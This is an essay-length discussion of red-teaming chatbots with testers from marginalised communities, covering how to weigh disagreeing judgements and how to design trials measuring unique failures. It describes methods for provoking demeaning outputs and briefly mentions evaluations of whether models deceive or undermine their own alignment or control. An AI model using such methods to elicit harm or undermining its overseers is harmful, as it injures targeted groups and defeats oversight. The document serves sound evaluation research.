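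### Dividing the work

Suppose an organiser has four Deaf testers and sixteen hearing testers for a week. If she assigned people to attack the model about their own communities, the Deaf testers would spend most of their time provoking insults against Deaf people. This is more distressing than judging responses, and there is weaker evidence that testers from the targeted community have an advantage at it. It would be better to first ask the Deaf testers which situations to test and which phrases to try. The hearing testers and an automated attacker could then produce most of the conversations.

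The Deaf testers should spend most of their remaining time judging answers, particularly those whose harm depends on how Deaf people take them. At least two Deaf testers should judge each of those answers separately. The organiser should mix in some harmless answers about Deaf people to see how often each judge wrongly marks one as harmful. Hearing testers can judge the obvious threats and slurs, and specialists can check factual advice.

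However, strictly separating attackers from judges would lose some follow-up attacks. Several of the Korean participants felt uneasy at an answer and pressed the chatbot further on the same point, whereas an attacker who doesn't notice the first hint of contempt will change the subject. Judges should therefore be able to send a conversation back with a suggested next prompt. Any Deaf tester who wants to attack the chatbot herself should have the chance. If the organiser also gives some hearing testers the same targets and time, the results will add to the very limited evidence on whether matching attackers works.

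## Deciding whose judgement counts and acting on it

A user asks a chatbot for a short speech to welcome a new manager who is deaf. The speech praises her record and adds that "you would never guess she was deaf". Three Deaf testers and five hearing testers read it. Two of the Deaf testers call the line demeaning, the third thinks it is a clumsy compliment, and none of the hearing testers sees anything wrong. The organiser has to record a verdict, and someone at the company then has to act on it.

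### Counting votes

If every tester has one vote, the speech passes by six to two. Voting is quick, but it gives a tester who noticed nothing the same weight as one who noticed something. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that majority voting discards what only a minority of evaluators can see. Their example is an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the model's output. Her colleagues outvote her, and the company treats her answer as noise.

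Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can be informative on factual questions as well as subjective ones, though many AI researchers assume that factual disagreement is just error to average away. They point out that medical experts disagree in informative ways about clinical data. They expect disagreement to be most valuable when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge that people get from their own situation, and social differences to matter less in routine work. If eight testers disagree about whether an answer contains a word on a list, someone has probably misread it. Disagreement about the line in the speech is more likely to be informative, because seeing the insult may depend on having heard the line before.

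If only the three Deaf testers vote, the result reverses, two to one. It would reverse again if one of the two in the majority changed her mind.

### Deferring to the Deaf testers

To defer is to accept another person's judgement because of who they are, without needing to be persuaded. The philosophers Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams argued in 2022 that there is a duty to do this. In their example, a non-binary person says that it is harmful to mark gender-neutral toilets with mermaids or aliens. They argue that a listener who is not transgender or non-binary should normally accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons, because the speaker has more expertise about that experience.

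The hearing testers cannot follow this rule here, because the Deaf testers disagree with each other. Siding with the two who object amounts to a majority vote among three people. If the organiser sides with whichever Deaf tester seems best informed, she is relying on her own judgement, which deference was supposed to replace.

Tilton and Toole argue in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* that people are wrong to cite standpoint theory, as they often do, in support of deference. They distinguish practical deference, such as deferring to climate scientists because one lacks the time to learn the science, from "pure" deference, the philosopher Sarah McGrath's term for deferring about truths that a person could not reach on her own. Standpoint theory would require pure deference only if marginalised people alone could achieve the relevant standpoint, and Tilton and Toole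 hold that anyone can achieve it through consciousness-raising.

This does not rule out practical deference. A team that must finish by Friday has much the same reason to defer to its Deaf testers as to climate scientists. Tilton and Toole also object to making a habit of deference, and that objection applies here too. Someone who defers treats the question as closed and stops looking for evidence. She may get this case right but fail to recognise the next one. If a product manager asks her what is wrong with the line, she can only send him to the Deaf testers, who then have to do all the explaining.

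Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that people outside a marginalised group have a duty to defer to its members' moral testimony about their experience, unless they have a good reason not to, such as signs of malice or prejudice. His example comes from a philosophy course he helped teach in an English prison. A prisoner told him that it was a real injustice to have gone several years without being offered a boiled egg. Chamberlain believed him, although he still cannot fully explain the injustice. He thinks outsiders misjudge such things because they cannot imagine how a small deprivation feels on top of all the others.

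Chamberlain also doubts that people can usually explain such judgements. He cites experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which people condemned strange acts and could not say why, but did not change their minds. But the acts were meant to be offensive and harmless, so the participants' certainty was not evidence that they had detected a harm. A tester who feels sure that an output is wrong but cannot say why may have noticed a real harm, or may be reacting, like Haidt's participants, to something offensive but harmless.

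Nobody with Nick's experience contradicted him, but the third Deaf tester contradicts the other two. If one of those two says "this demeans me", she is reporting her own experience and Chamberlain's duty clearly applies, but if she says that it demeans Deaf people in general, the third tester has as much standing to deny it.

The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Chamberlain wants philosophers to begin by trusting marginalised people and then examine the question with them, and Tilton and Toole also want inquiry to continue. They differ mainly over what to believe if the inquiry finds no reasons. A red team can often avoid that question, because changing the line takes very little work and the organiser can report it and ask for a better one without being sure that it is demeaning. When a repair would take a lot of work or make the product worse for other people, the organiser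 needs to be more certain.

### Giving some testers extra weight

Tilton and Toole propose giving "special weight" to marginalised people's testimony on subjects where their marginalisation is relevant, but they do not say how much weight. The basic case for weighting testers' judgements unequally is that the testers may not be epistemic peers, because some may be more likely than others to be right.

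Bayes' rule gives the correct weights if the organiser knows how reliable each tester is. Suppose that half of all disputed lines like this one are demeaning. Suppose also that a Deaf tester judges such lines correctly 80% of the time and a hearing tester 60% of the time, whether or not the line is demeaning, and that they make their mistakes independently. Each Deaf tester's verdict then changes the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each hearing tester's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds that the line is demeaning are

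(4 × 4) / (4 × 1.5⁵) ≈ 0.53,

which is a probability of about 35%. The line still passes, although each Deaf tester's verdict counts for as much as 3.4 hearing testers' verdicts. Two of the Deaf testers cancel each other out, which leaves one against five.

The result depends heavily on what the organiser assumes about the hearing testers:

| Assumption about the five hearing testers | Probability that the line is demeaning |
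|---|---|
| Each is right 60% of the time, independently | 35% |
| Each is right 55% of the time, independently | 59% |
| Each is right 60% of the time, but all five always agree | 73% |
| Each flags 10% of demeaning lines and 2% of harmless ones, independently | 72% |

Five hearing testers who always agree provide no more evidence than one. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue more generally that agreement is stronger confirmation when people reach it through different reasoning or evidence. In the last row, the hearing testers miss nine out of ten demeaning lines, so their not flagging this line is only weak evidence that it isn't demeaning.

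To choose between these rows, an organiser would need a set of outputs whose correct labels she already knew, and for subtle insults she will rarely have one. A weighted vote therefore looks more exact than it is. To use one, though, she must at least state how reliable she thinks each tester is, which a simple majority vote doesn't require.

She should also weight testers' verdicts individually where she can. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* gives the example of two people from the same racial minority, only one of whom has suffered discrimination. Someone investigating racism should look first to that person. Similarly, if the third Deaf tester lost her hearing last year and has never come across the line before, her verdict should count for less.

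But an organiser can misuse this reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with her. Tilton and Toole warn against assuming that marginalised people who reject a progressive consensus have absorbed the ideology that oppresses them. Some have, but others may have a legitimate criticism. The third tester may have heard the line many times and decided after some thought that it is harmless. The organiser should find out whether this is so before she gives the tester's vote less weight.

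"Zetetic" means concerned with inquiry, and the essay's proposal is about where to look for evidence rather than whom to believe. An investigator who knows only which group people belong to should seek evidence from the oppressed, because on average they are more likely to have it. This falls short of complete deference. If the vote is split, the organiser can show the speech to more Deaf people, from different backgrounds, before asking any more hearing people.

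### Exchanging reasons

The organiser could also ask the testers to explain their judgements to a third person, as STAR did with its arbitrators. One of the two who object might say that the line is a compliment only if being deaf is something to hide, and that nobody would write "you would never guess she had a degree". The third Deaf tester might reply that she has said the same thing about herself in job interviews. A hearing tester might admit that he took the line as praise for how well the manager speaks.

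A hearing tester can now assess the objection without being Deaf, and may later recognise that it also applies when a chatbot says someone "doesn't look autistic". He would not have learned this by deferring. The bias paradox implies that the third person has a standpoint too, so she should write down what persuaded her in enough detail for others to challenge it.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that people produce more and better evidence when they expect to have to justify themselves. They cite research in which groups that argued did better on logic puzzles. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others that the answer is right, which is often impossible in a dispute about whether something expresses contempt. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw their recommendations from research in philosophy, psychology and the study of organisations, and do not test them on a red team.

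This method takes longest and favours people who argue well. A Deaf tester with a sound objection may lose to a more fluent hearing colleague. Pearlman and Williams add that always asking marginalised people for reasons can exploit them, because it treats them as unpaid spokespeople for their group. Paying them for their time removes part of this problem. A cheaper alternative to a meeting is for testers to write a sentence or two with each verdict and read any opposing reasons before confirming it. Deaf testers whose first language is a sign language should be able to answer in it.

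When testers disagree about an output, the best default seems to be for them to exchange reasons, with two safeguards. If two in-group testers have separately objected, the output should stay in the report whatever the others think. If the testers still disagree after exchanging reasons, the report should include the split, for example, that two of three Deaf testers objected and five hearing testers did not. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that disagreement is evidence about how far to trust a verdict, and a developer who reads only "passed" will be more confident in the output than the eight testers were.

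### When two marginalised groups disagree

Suppose a young woman tells a chatbot that her parents are Muslim immigrants and asks how to tell them she is gay. The chatbot warns that Muslim families often react violently. Two Muslim testers object to the stereotype. Two gay testers want to keep the warning, because some young people are attacked or lose their homes when they come out. Deferring to marginalised testers would require the organiser to accept both judgements, even though they conflict, and giving both pairs the same extra weight would still leave a tie.

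In this case both pairs may be right. The Muslim testers have evidence about how people use that generalisation against them, and the gay testers have evidence about what can go wrong when someone comes out. The chatbot could ask what her parents have said about gay people and whether she has somewhere safe to stay. These questions would help a young person from any family and don't require a claim about Muslims. Testers are more likely to think of such an answer if they exchange reasons than if they vote on the original one. People who are both gay and Muslim would be particularly worth asking, though one or two could not speak for all.

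Chamberlain discusses a case where the groups' interests are harder to separate. Peter, a character invented by the philosopher Karen Jones, is bad at recognising subtle sexism and racism. The women he lives with tell him that three male housemates are sexist and racist, and Chamberlain thinks he should believe them. But if the women repeatedly accused only non-white men, Peter should remember the racist stereotype of such men as sexual predators. He might then suspend judgement and investigate. The women would still recognise sexism better than Peter, but that would not make them reliable about race.

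When men and women disagree about whether women are unjustly taking men's jobs, Chamberlain would trust the women, partly because they are the more marginalised group. That argument does not help when two marginalised groups disagree, unless someone can rank them by how marginalised they are, and there is no sensible way to do so.

Some conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and understood each other's position. Blind people may want software that describes photographs to say whether someone looks like a man or a woman, since sighted people can see this for themselves. Transgender people may not want software to guess their gender. More evidence about the harm to each group would help, but the company would still have to decide whose interest should give way, and it should tell both groups how it decided.

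### What happens to the report

If the organiser reports the line about the deaf manager, the first obstacle may be the reporting form. In *Organization Matters*, the interview study from China, an outside expert had to test a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. On a social media company's team, each of the four members had a separate list of keywords and discussed nothing else. No word in "You would never guess she was deaf" is likely to be on such a list.

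Broader categories can also narrow what testers find. Singh and colleagues describe a 2023 public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in which the organisers gave participants 21 types of harm to look for. One practitioner valued such lists because they make sure testers cover known problems, but said people fall back on them even when told to look further. Another objected that guidelines on what counts as harmful replace testers' values with those of someone far away. A form can keep the categories and add a box for anything that does not fit, but the box only helps if somebody reads what testers write there.

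The company may also not accept one example as enough evidence. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "you cannot make a policy on one example", and that people first look for similar cases and a pattern. This is reasonable because a single speech may be a fluke. But measuring one harm delays work on others, so whoever sets the priorities also decides which reports wait. The organiser can improve this report's chances by generating a few hundred welcome speeches, some for managers with disabilities and some for managers without, and counting how often the chatbot praises someone for not seeming disabled.

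Developers may also give a tester less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her identity, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. A developer commits it if he would believe a hearing linguist who objected to the line but dismisses a Deaf tester as oversensitive. If he would have rejected the report from anyone because the repair is expensive, he may be wrong, but he has not committed testimonial injustice.

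*Organization Matters* provides much better evidence that cost hinders acting on what testers find. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when changes are expensive. One tester's boss hinted that it would be better to let the "blue team", the people defending the system, win. Another tester found that his team could interrupt the core functions of weather-prediction software. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

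The evidence about identity is thin. According to the study's discussion, women were more alert to unfairness, and male colleagues sometimes dismissed their concerns. But only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and the man cited as evidence of this dismissal is used earlier in the study as an example of colleagues dismissing men's concerns. Junior testers also met more resistance, according to the discussion, but it does not compare how companies treated similar reports from senior staff. Low status plausibly made the junior testers' reports easier to ignore. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

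A company could check for testimonial injustice by comparing how often its developers act on similarly serious reports from different groups of testers. Removing testers' names might reduce prejudice, but removing all mention of their group would hide useful evidence, such as the fact that the people who objected were Deaf. The company also needs to watch for harms that testers don't report. Tilton and Toole note that people who expect others to disbelieve them often say nothing, so a low number of complaints may mean only that testers have given up on reporting.

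Even a report that everyone accepts can be hard to act on. Singh and colleagues' interviewees stressed that developers cannot repair a model the way they patch ordinary software. Developers often change the system around the model instead, for example by adding a filter or rewriting users' prompts. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races, which many people attributed to a hidden step that added diversity terms to users' prompts to reduce bias. A crude repair to the welcome speech could go wrong in a similar way. Telling the chatbot never to mention deafness would stop this remark, but the chatbot might also leave out the manager's years of work for Deaf people's rights. The testers who objected should therefore see the new version.

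Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told outside testers what they had done about a finding. One tester learned only that the developers might use his team's prompts to update the safety filters. Someone who worked on training models said that the people who know how to reduce a harm are often far removed from the customers who decide how to use the model. One remedy is to name a person who must answer every report by a set date and give a reason if the company decides to do nothing. The testers could then challenge that reason.

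One practitioner urged publishing the findings, which would put more pressure on companies. Singh and colleagues caution that requiring companies to publish could discourage them from testing at all.

### Who gets inside access

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much closer access than most red teamers have. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all specialise in studying AI systems.

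None of the named organisations represents a marginalised community, which is not surprising given what they are there to examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Being Deaf gives a tester no special knowledge of either subject. The companies may also consult communities in ways the lists do not show.

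The terms of access would be useful to a community group, though. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Apollo Research may explain publicly what limits it worked under. A Deaf organisation with similar rights could report that a company had left the welcome speech unchanged. The organisation would probably struggle to meet Anthropic's present criteria, because Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models' capabilities. It could work with a technical partner, or a company could write separate criteria for evaluating harms to the people who use its products.

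### A say without better knowledge

If the five hearing testers learned to find every failure that the Deaf testers found, the team would lose its epistemic reason for recruiting Deaf testers, which is that they know something the team lacks. Deaf people would still have to live with how the chatbot talks about them, and many people think this entitles them to a say in the rules it follows, whether or not they are better at detecting harm.

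Several of the philosophers discussed here leave room for reasons to include people or defer to them that aren't about knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that including different perspectives is also a matter of fair procedure, although their own argument is about knowledge. Chamberlain agrees with Pearlman and Williams that there are moral reasons to defer as well as epistemic ones, and *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* leaves the question open. Singh and colleagues make a political case, starting from the philosopher John Dewey's idea that people affected by a common problem can organise as a public, and that democracy should bring their conflicting interests into the open. They criticise public red teaming for letting people test finished systems but not shape systems still in development.

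The fairness argument leads to different arrangements from the epistemic one. A company that wants better detection should choose testers by a trial task and stop recruiting from a group when its members no longer add anything. To treat Deaf people fairly, however, a company cannot exclude those who are bad at spotting insults, since they have to live with the product too. It could let Deaf organisations choose representatives, and give those representatives some power over what counts as a failure and which repairs come first. Hiring three Deaf testers would not achieve this, because nobody chose them to speak for other Deaf people and the company can ignore what they say.

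One objection is that a company is not a government and that people who dislike its chatbot can use another. This has some force for a chatbot that writes speeches, but much less for one that handles benefit claims or screens job applicants, because the people affected usually cannot go elsewhere. Another objection is that everyone affected, including members of dominant groups, has the same claim. That is true, but dominant groups are usually already well represented among the people who make the decisions.

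Having a say also does not make anyone right about the facts. A company that includes Deaf people for fairness should not advertise that its testing has become more accurate unless it has measured an improvement.

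## Measuring whether the added testers found more

Testers added from a marginalised community will probably find something new, because almost any extra tester does. To learn whether recruiting from that community made a difference, a company has to estimate what more testers of the usual kind would have found for the same money.

The company should count unique findings, meaning confirmed failures that one team found and the comparison team did not. Totals don't measure this. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day US government exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems, but that figure doesn't show how many of the 139 another 40 people would have found. Success rates don't measure it either. STAR found no clear difference between in-group and out-group attackers' success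 rates, but *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such rates do not show whether a method found many different failures or triggered the same one repeatedly.

### A trial that could show the claim is false

Suppose a company wants to know whether Dalit testers, who come from the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, would improve its search for demeaning answers from a Hindi-language chatbot. It already has one standard team's findings to use as a baseline. It then recruits further teams of three kinds:

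- Dalit testers
- non-Dalit testers with the same hours and training
- non-Dalit testers with the same hours and training, plus a briefing from Dalit advisers

Every team gets the same version of the chatbot, the same instructions and the same budget. The company can randomly choose which non-Dalit testers receive the briefing, but it can't randomly assign caste, so it has to match the teams as closely as possible in other ways.

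Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming studies often compare results obtained under unequal conditions. They liken this to judging a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the three-year rate for an old one. In red teaming, a team that can run each prompt ten times and report the worst answer will have a higher success rate than a team that gets one try.

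The company also needs a rule for when two findings are the same failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a fixed list of categories, measuring how similar the outputs are, or asking whether existing repairs would fix the new failure. The third method suits red teaming best. If the chatbot assumes that a street sweeper must be Dalit and makes the same assumption about a leather worker, one repair would probably fix both, so they count as one failure. If it advises a landlord to check applicants' surnames, which often reveal caste, that is a different failure. Whoever merges the duplicates should not know which team reported each finding.

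A panel then confirms each failure. Half its members should be Dalit, and none should know who found the failure. Because a prompt's wording can reveal the finder, the company should ask the panel at the end to guess which kind of team produced each finding. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding did not work.

The panel should be free to leave a case undecided. In a pilot by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, although the rules concerned only television spoilers, meal requirements and travel facts. IMDA also noticed that when a prompt forces a choice, such as which of two groups is more likely to commit a crime, the chatbot may just pick the group named first, so someone should repeat the prompt with the order swapped.

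Luck also affects who gets a harmful answer. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that some prompts with no failures in five runs failed when run more often. A prompt that produces an insult one time in ten has a 59% chance of producing none in five runs. If two teams wrote nearly the same prompt and only one got the insult, the company should run the other team's prompt about 30 times before calling the finding unique.

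Before testing starts, the company should write down how large a gain would be worth paying for and what each result would mean:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Dalit teams confirm more caste failures than unbriefed teams and add more to the baseline | An epistemic advantage about caste |
| The same, but briefed teams do as well as Dalit teams | An advantage that Dalit advisers can pass on in a briefing |
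| Dalit teams confirm no more caste failures than unbriefed teams but add more to the baseline | Diversity only |
| Dalit teams confirm no more caste failures and add no more to the baseline | Neither |

### An invented result

Suppose the baseline team confirms 60 failures and a Dalit team confirms 50, of which 20 are already on the baseline list. The Dalit team has added 30 failures, and a manager might announce that the company would have missed them if it hadn't recruited Dalit testers.

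But a second standard team also confirms 50 failures, 40 of them already on the baseline list, so the company could have found 10 new ones without changing whom it recruited. The gain from changing the team's make-up is therefore 20 failures, not 30.

If a briefed team confirms 50 failures, 28 of which are also in the baseline, it adds 22 new ones. The briefing then accounts for 12 of the 20, and having Dalit people do the testing accounts for the other 8. A company that could get most of the gain from an afternoon with advisers might reasonably do only that, though Dalit testers might also do better after a briefing.

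The Dalit team and the second standard team each found 50 failures, so the totals show no advantage. Sorting the failures by subject might show one. If 25 of the Dalit team's failures concern caste, compared with 5 of the second standard team's, the Dalit team is much better at finding caste failures and worse at finding others.

### Other explanations for the gain

Even a gain of 20 may have little to do with being Dalit. If the Dalit testers wrote in Hindi and the others in English, the Dalit testers might have found more because harmful responses were easier to elicit in Hindi. In IMDA's in-person exercise, annotators confirmed 67.2% of the responses that testers flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. Different annotators judged the two sets, which may explain part of the gap.

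Local knowledge is harder to separate from caste. Someone from a village in Bihar knows which surnames and jobs people there associate with which caste, whatever her own caste is. It is therefore best to compare Dalit testers from Bihar with dominant-caste testers from the same districts who also write in Hindi. A comparison with testers from London would mix up the effects of being Dalit and being from Bihar.

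Effort can also differ between groups. The 54 experts at IMDA's in-person event flagged 2,209 responses, of which annotators confirmed 1,335 (60%). The 308 online participants flagged 3,104, of which annotators confirmed 1,887 (61%). Although the confirmation rates were almost the same, the experts averaged about 25 confirmed failures each and the online participants about 6. This may reflect the experts' knowledge, or just that they were at a scheduled event while the online participants could log in whenever they liked over 12 days. Teams at the in-person event could also earn ten bonus points for every ten unique failures. Any such bonus in a trial has to be the same for every team.

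NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded and how much effort it took. Software can record the number of attempts more reliably than testers can report it. The company should compare the teams' lists after equal numbers of hours and attempts, because new types of failure become harder to find as testing continues. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If so, going from 100 failures to 200 reveals only as many new types as going from 50 to 100. A team that works twice as long will have a longer list but fewer new types per hour, so comparing either the totals or the hourly rates would be unfair.

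Some testers are also better at handling chatbots. The company could give everyone an unrelated task first, such as getting a chatbot to reveal the end of a film, and use the scores to form teams of similar skill.

Small differences in how instructions are worded can affect the results. In Feffer and colleagues' simulations, naming a different type of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for attacking a different model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not, though other features of the instructions may explain part of that difference. A company that gave only its Dalit team examples of caste insults therefore could not tell whether the testers or the examples had produced any gain.

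### Estimating how many failures remain

The overlap between the failures two teams find can help the company estimate how many failures nobody has found. The method is called capture-recapture and comes from counting wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches 60 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 50 fish, and 20 of them have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 40% of the fish in the lake have marks, so there are about 60 / 0.4 = 150 fish.

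Software engineers apply the same reasoning to bugs. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), it requires the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found and the number that both found. For the baseline and Dalit teams, these are 40, 30 and 20. The estimate is

60 × 50 / 20 = 150 failures in all.

The two teams have found 90 between them, so 60 would remain.

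The two standard teams' results give a very different estimate for the same chatbot, 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. That must be too low, because the baseline and Dalit teams together found 90.

The formula assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first team found it. Two standard teams tend to find the same familiar failures, which makes their overlap large and the estimate too low. If Dalit testers and standard testers each notice failures that the other group overlooks, their overlap will be small and the estimate too high. The privilege thesis predicts this second pattern, so if it is true, the figure of 150 is probably too high.

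Here is one way the invented result could have come about in a chatbot with only 120 failures:

| | Caste failures | Other failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Baseline team finds | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Dalit team finds | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Both teams find | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 30 | 90 | 150 |

The baseline team finds a fifth of all caste failures and a fifth of the 25 caste failures that the Dalit team finds. It finds 60% of all other failures and 60% of the 25 other failures that the Dalit team finds. The formula therefore works for each type separately, but it overestimates the number of failures still to be found when the company combines the types. Only 30 remain, 4 of which concern caste, but the combined estimate is 60.

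Separate estimates are better but still fragile. If the two teams shared only four caste failures instead of five, the estimate for caste would rise from 30 to about 38. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more complicated versions of the method, which allow for some bugs being harder to find and some testers being better at finding them. In their usual form, these versions do not allow for a tester who is good at finding one kind of bug and bad at finding another, which is what matters here.

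The method also fails if the company counts prompts instead of failures. The students in Rastogi and colleagues' study wrote 20,553 different prompts and the online contest's participants wrote 2,396, with 83 in common. With these figures, the formula gives about 590,000, which is at best an estimate of the number of ways to word a request.

Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a new type of failure, which is more useful for deciding when to stop testing. They build on the older Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of types seen only once by the number of conversations. If 1,000 conversations contain 30 such types, the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new one is about 3%. Their version gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every conversation and stops as soon as it is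 low enough. On records of AI coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%.

The conversations have to be a random sample of real use, or differ from one in a known way, so a red team's attacks can't serve as the sample. The overall chance of a new failure can also be low even when the chance for a small community is high. If 0.5% of conversations involved caste and each revealed a new failure, the overall chance would still be only 0.5%. The company would have to sample those conversations separately.

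### How large the trial has to be

A trial needs more than one team of each kind, because a single tester can make a team look exceptional. In the online contest, for example, one person wrote most of the prompts that had no counterpart among those written by Rastogi and colleagues' students. A trial should therefore also report how many testers contributed to each team's unique findings.

If chance alone determined the ranking, three Dalit teams would all rank above three standard teams one time in 20, and four would all rank above four one time in 70. The number of teams needed depends on how much teams of the same kind vary. If the number of failures they add has a standard deviation of 10, a trial with six teams of each kind would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 20. It would need about 17 of each to have about the same chance of detecting a gain of 10.

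It would be cheaper to have testers work alone and then combine their lists to simulate teams. But this would remove the discussion through which, according to Collins and Engelstad, people make the most of what they know.

Finding nothing also means little unless the team has tried enough prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 1% of prompts produce a harmful answer, a tester needs 299 prompts to get the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. If 0.1% do, she needs about 3,000. The prompts also have to be roughly independent, so 299 versions of one job interview would not be enough. If 1% of prompts produce a harmful answer, a Dalit team that tries 50 has a 61% chance of finding nothing.

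Kaur also argues that a high success rate does not make a test informative. Suppose a team gets harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it gets none from a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it gets harmful answers from 90% of both, getting none from a new model is no evidence either way. The company could check for this by giving every team two versions of the chatbot, from before and after it repaired a set of known caste failures. A team that reports those failures equally often in both versions is probably not detecting them reliably.

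### Weighting failures by severity

A simple count gives a clumsy compliment the same weight as advice to refuse someone a flat. Suppose 27 of the 30 failures that the Dalit team adds are mild and 3 are serious, while the second standard team adds 2 mild failures and 8 serious ones. If a serious failure counts as five mild ones, both teams score 42 and the gain of 20 disappears.

The company should therefore fix the weights before it sees the results, and have the panel rate each failure without knowing who found it. Disabled raters gave ableist comments higher scores than non-disabled raters, so the two halves of the panel may also rate severity differently. The company can report the result separately for each half's ratings, along with the unweighted count.

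An evaluation could also report several measures separately instead of combining them into one score. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this, and its measures include unique confirmed failures per unit of time, their severity, the rate of false positives and how often the failures recur. These measures would also work for human teams.

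### Comparing people with automated attackers

Automated attackers are increasingly the alternative to recruiting more people. *AIRTBench* (Landers, 2025) tested language models on 70 AI security puzzles. The models failed many, but solved others in minutes, where people typically take hours or days. However, each puzzle had a definite solution, so no panel had to decide whether an attack had worked. Comparing automated attackers with human testers at eliciting demeaning answers would still depend on people's judgement.

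*AutoPI* (2026) notes that several automated attackers also settled on a few techniques, and recommends reporting the range of techniques as well as the success rate. The personas in *PersonaTeaming* raised the success rate by up to 144.1%, but the comparison was only with another automated method. It is still unknown how an AI model playing a Dalit woman would compare with an actual Dalit woman as a tester.

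In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), people write adversarial prompts for image generators and AI produces many more based on them. The company could use this method to run a cheaper trial. It could take 100 prompts by Dalit testers and 100 by standard testers, have the same AI model expand each set to 10,000, and compare the confirmed failures. If the Dalit testers' set still produced more caste failures, their knowledge would be adding something that automated expansion of the standard prompts did not.

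The panel could not read all 20,000 answers. IMDA had far fewer answers and still found annotation the hardest part of its exercise. The panel should judge random samples of the same size from each set. An AI model could sort the answers first, but it might discard the subtle insults that the trial is meant to find.

### Checking against failures in real use

A failure that testers can provoke may be rare in ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues suggest red teaming to find failures, and field testing, in which people use the system normally, to find out how common those failures are.

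NIST's pilot shows that the two can give different pictures. It scored three applications for risk from 0 to 10, using scripted prompts, red teamers and ordinary users:

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method gave the highest score for one application. The scores are rough, because the scripted tests used three to eight prompts per application and each method combined different kinds of ratings, but they are still a reason not to generalise from a trial on one product.

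After release, the company can compare each team's list with the failures that users report. If users keep reporting caste failures that only the Dalit teams had found, those findings mattered outside the trial. But the comparison is unfair to teams whose findings the company acted on, because users will not report a failure that no longer happens. Some users also don't report failures because they expect nobody to listen.

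The company can avoid the first problem by testing an older version of the chatbot for which it already has user complaints. Suppose the complaints include 40 confirmed caste failures and that, without having seen them, Dalit teams find an average of 24 of them and standard teams find 10. This would be strong evidence of an advantage, because neither the testers nor the panel chose the 40 failures. To include people who don't normally complain, the company could pay Dalit organisations to collect examples from their members before the trial.
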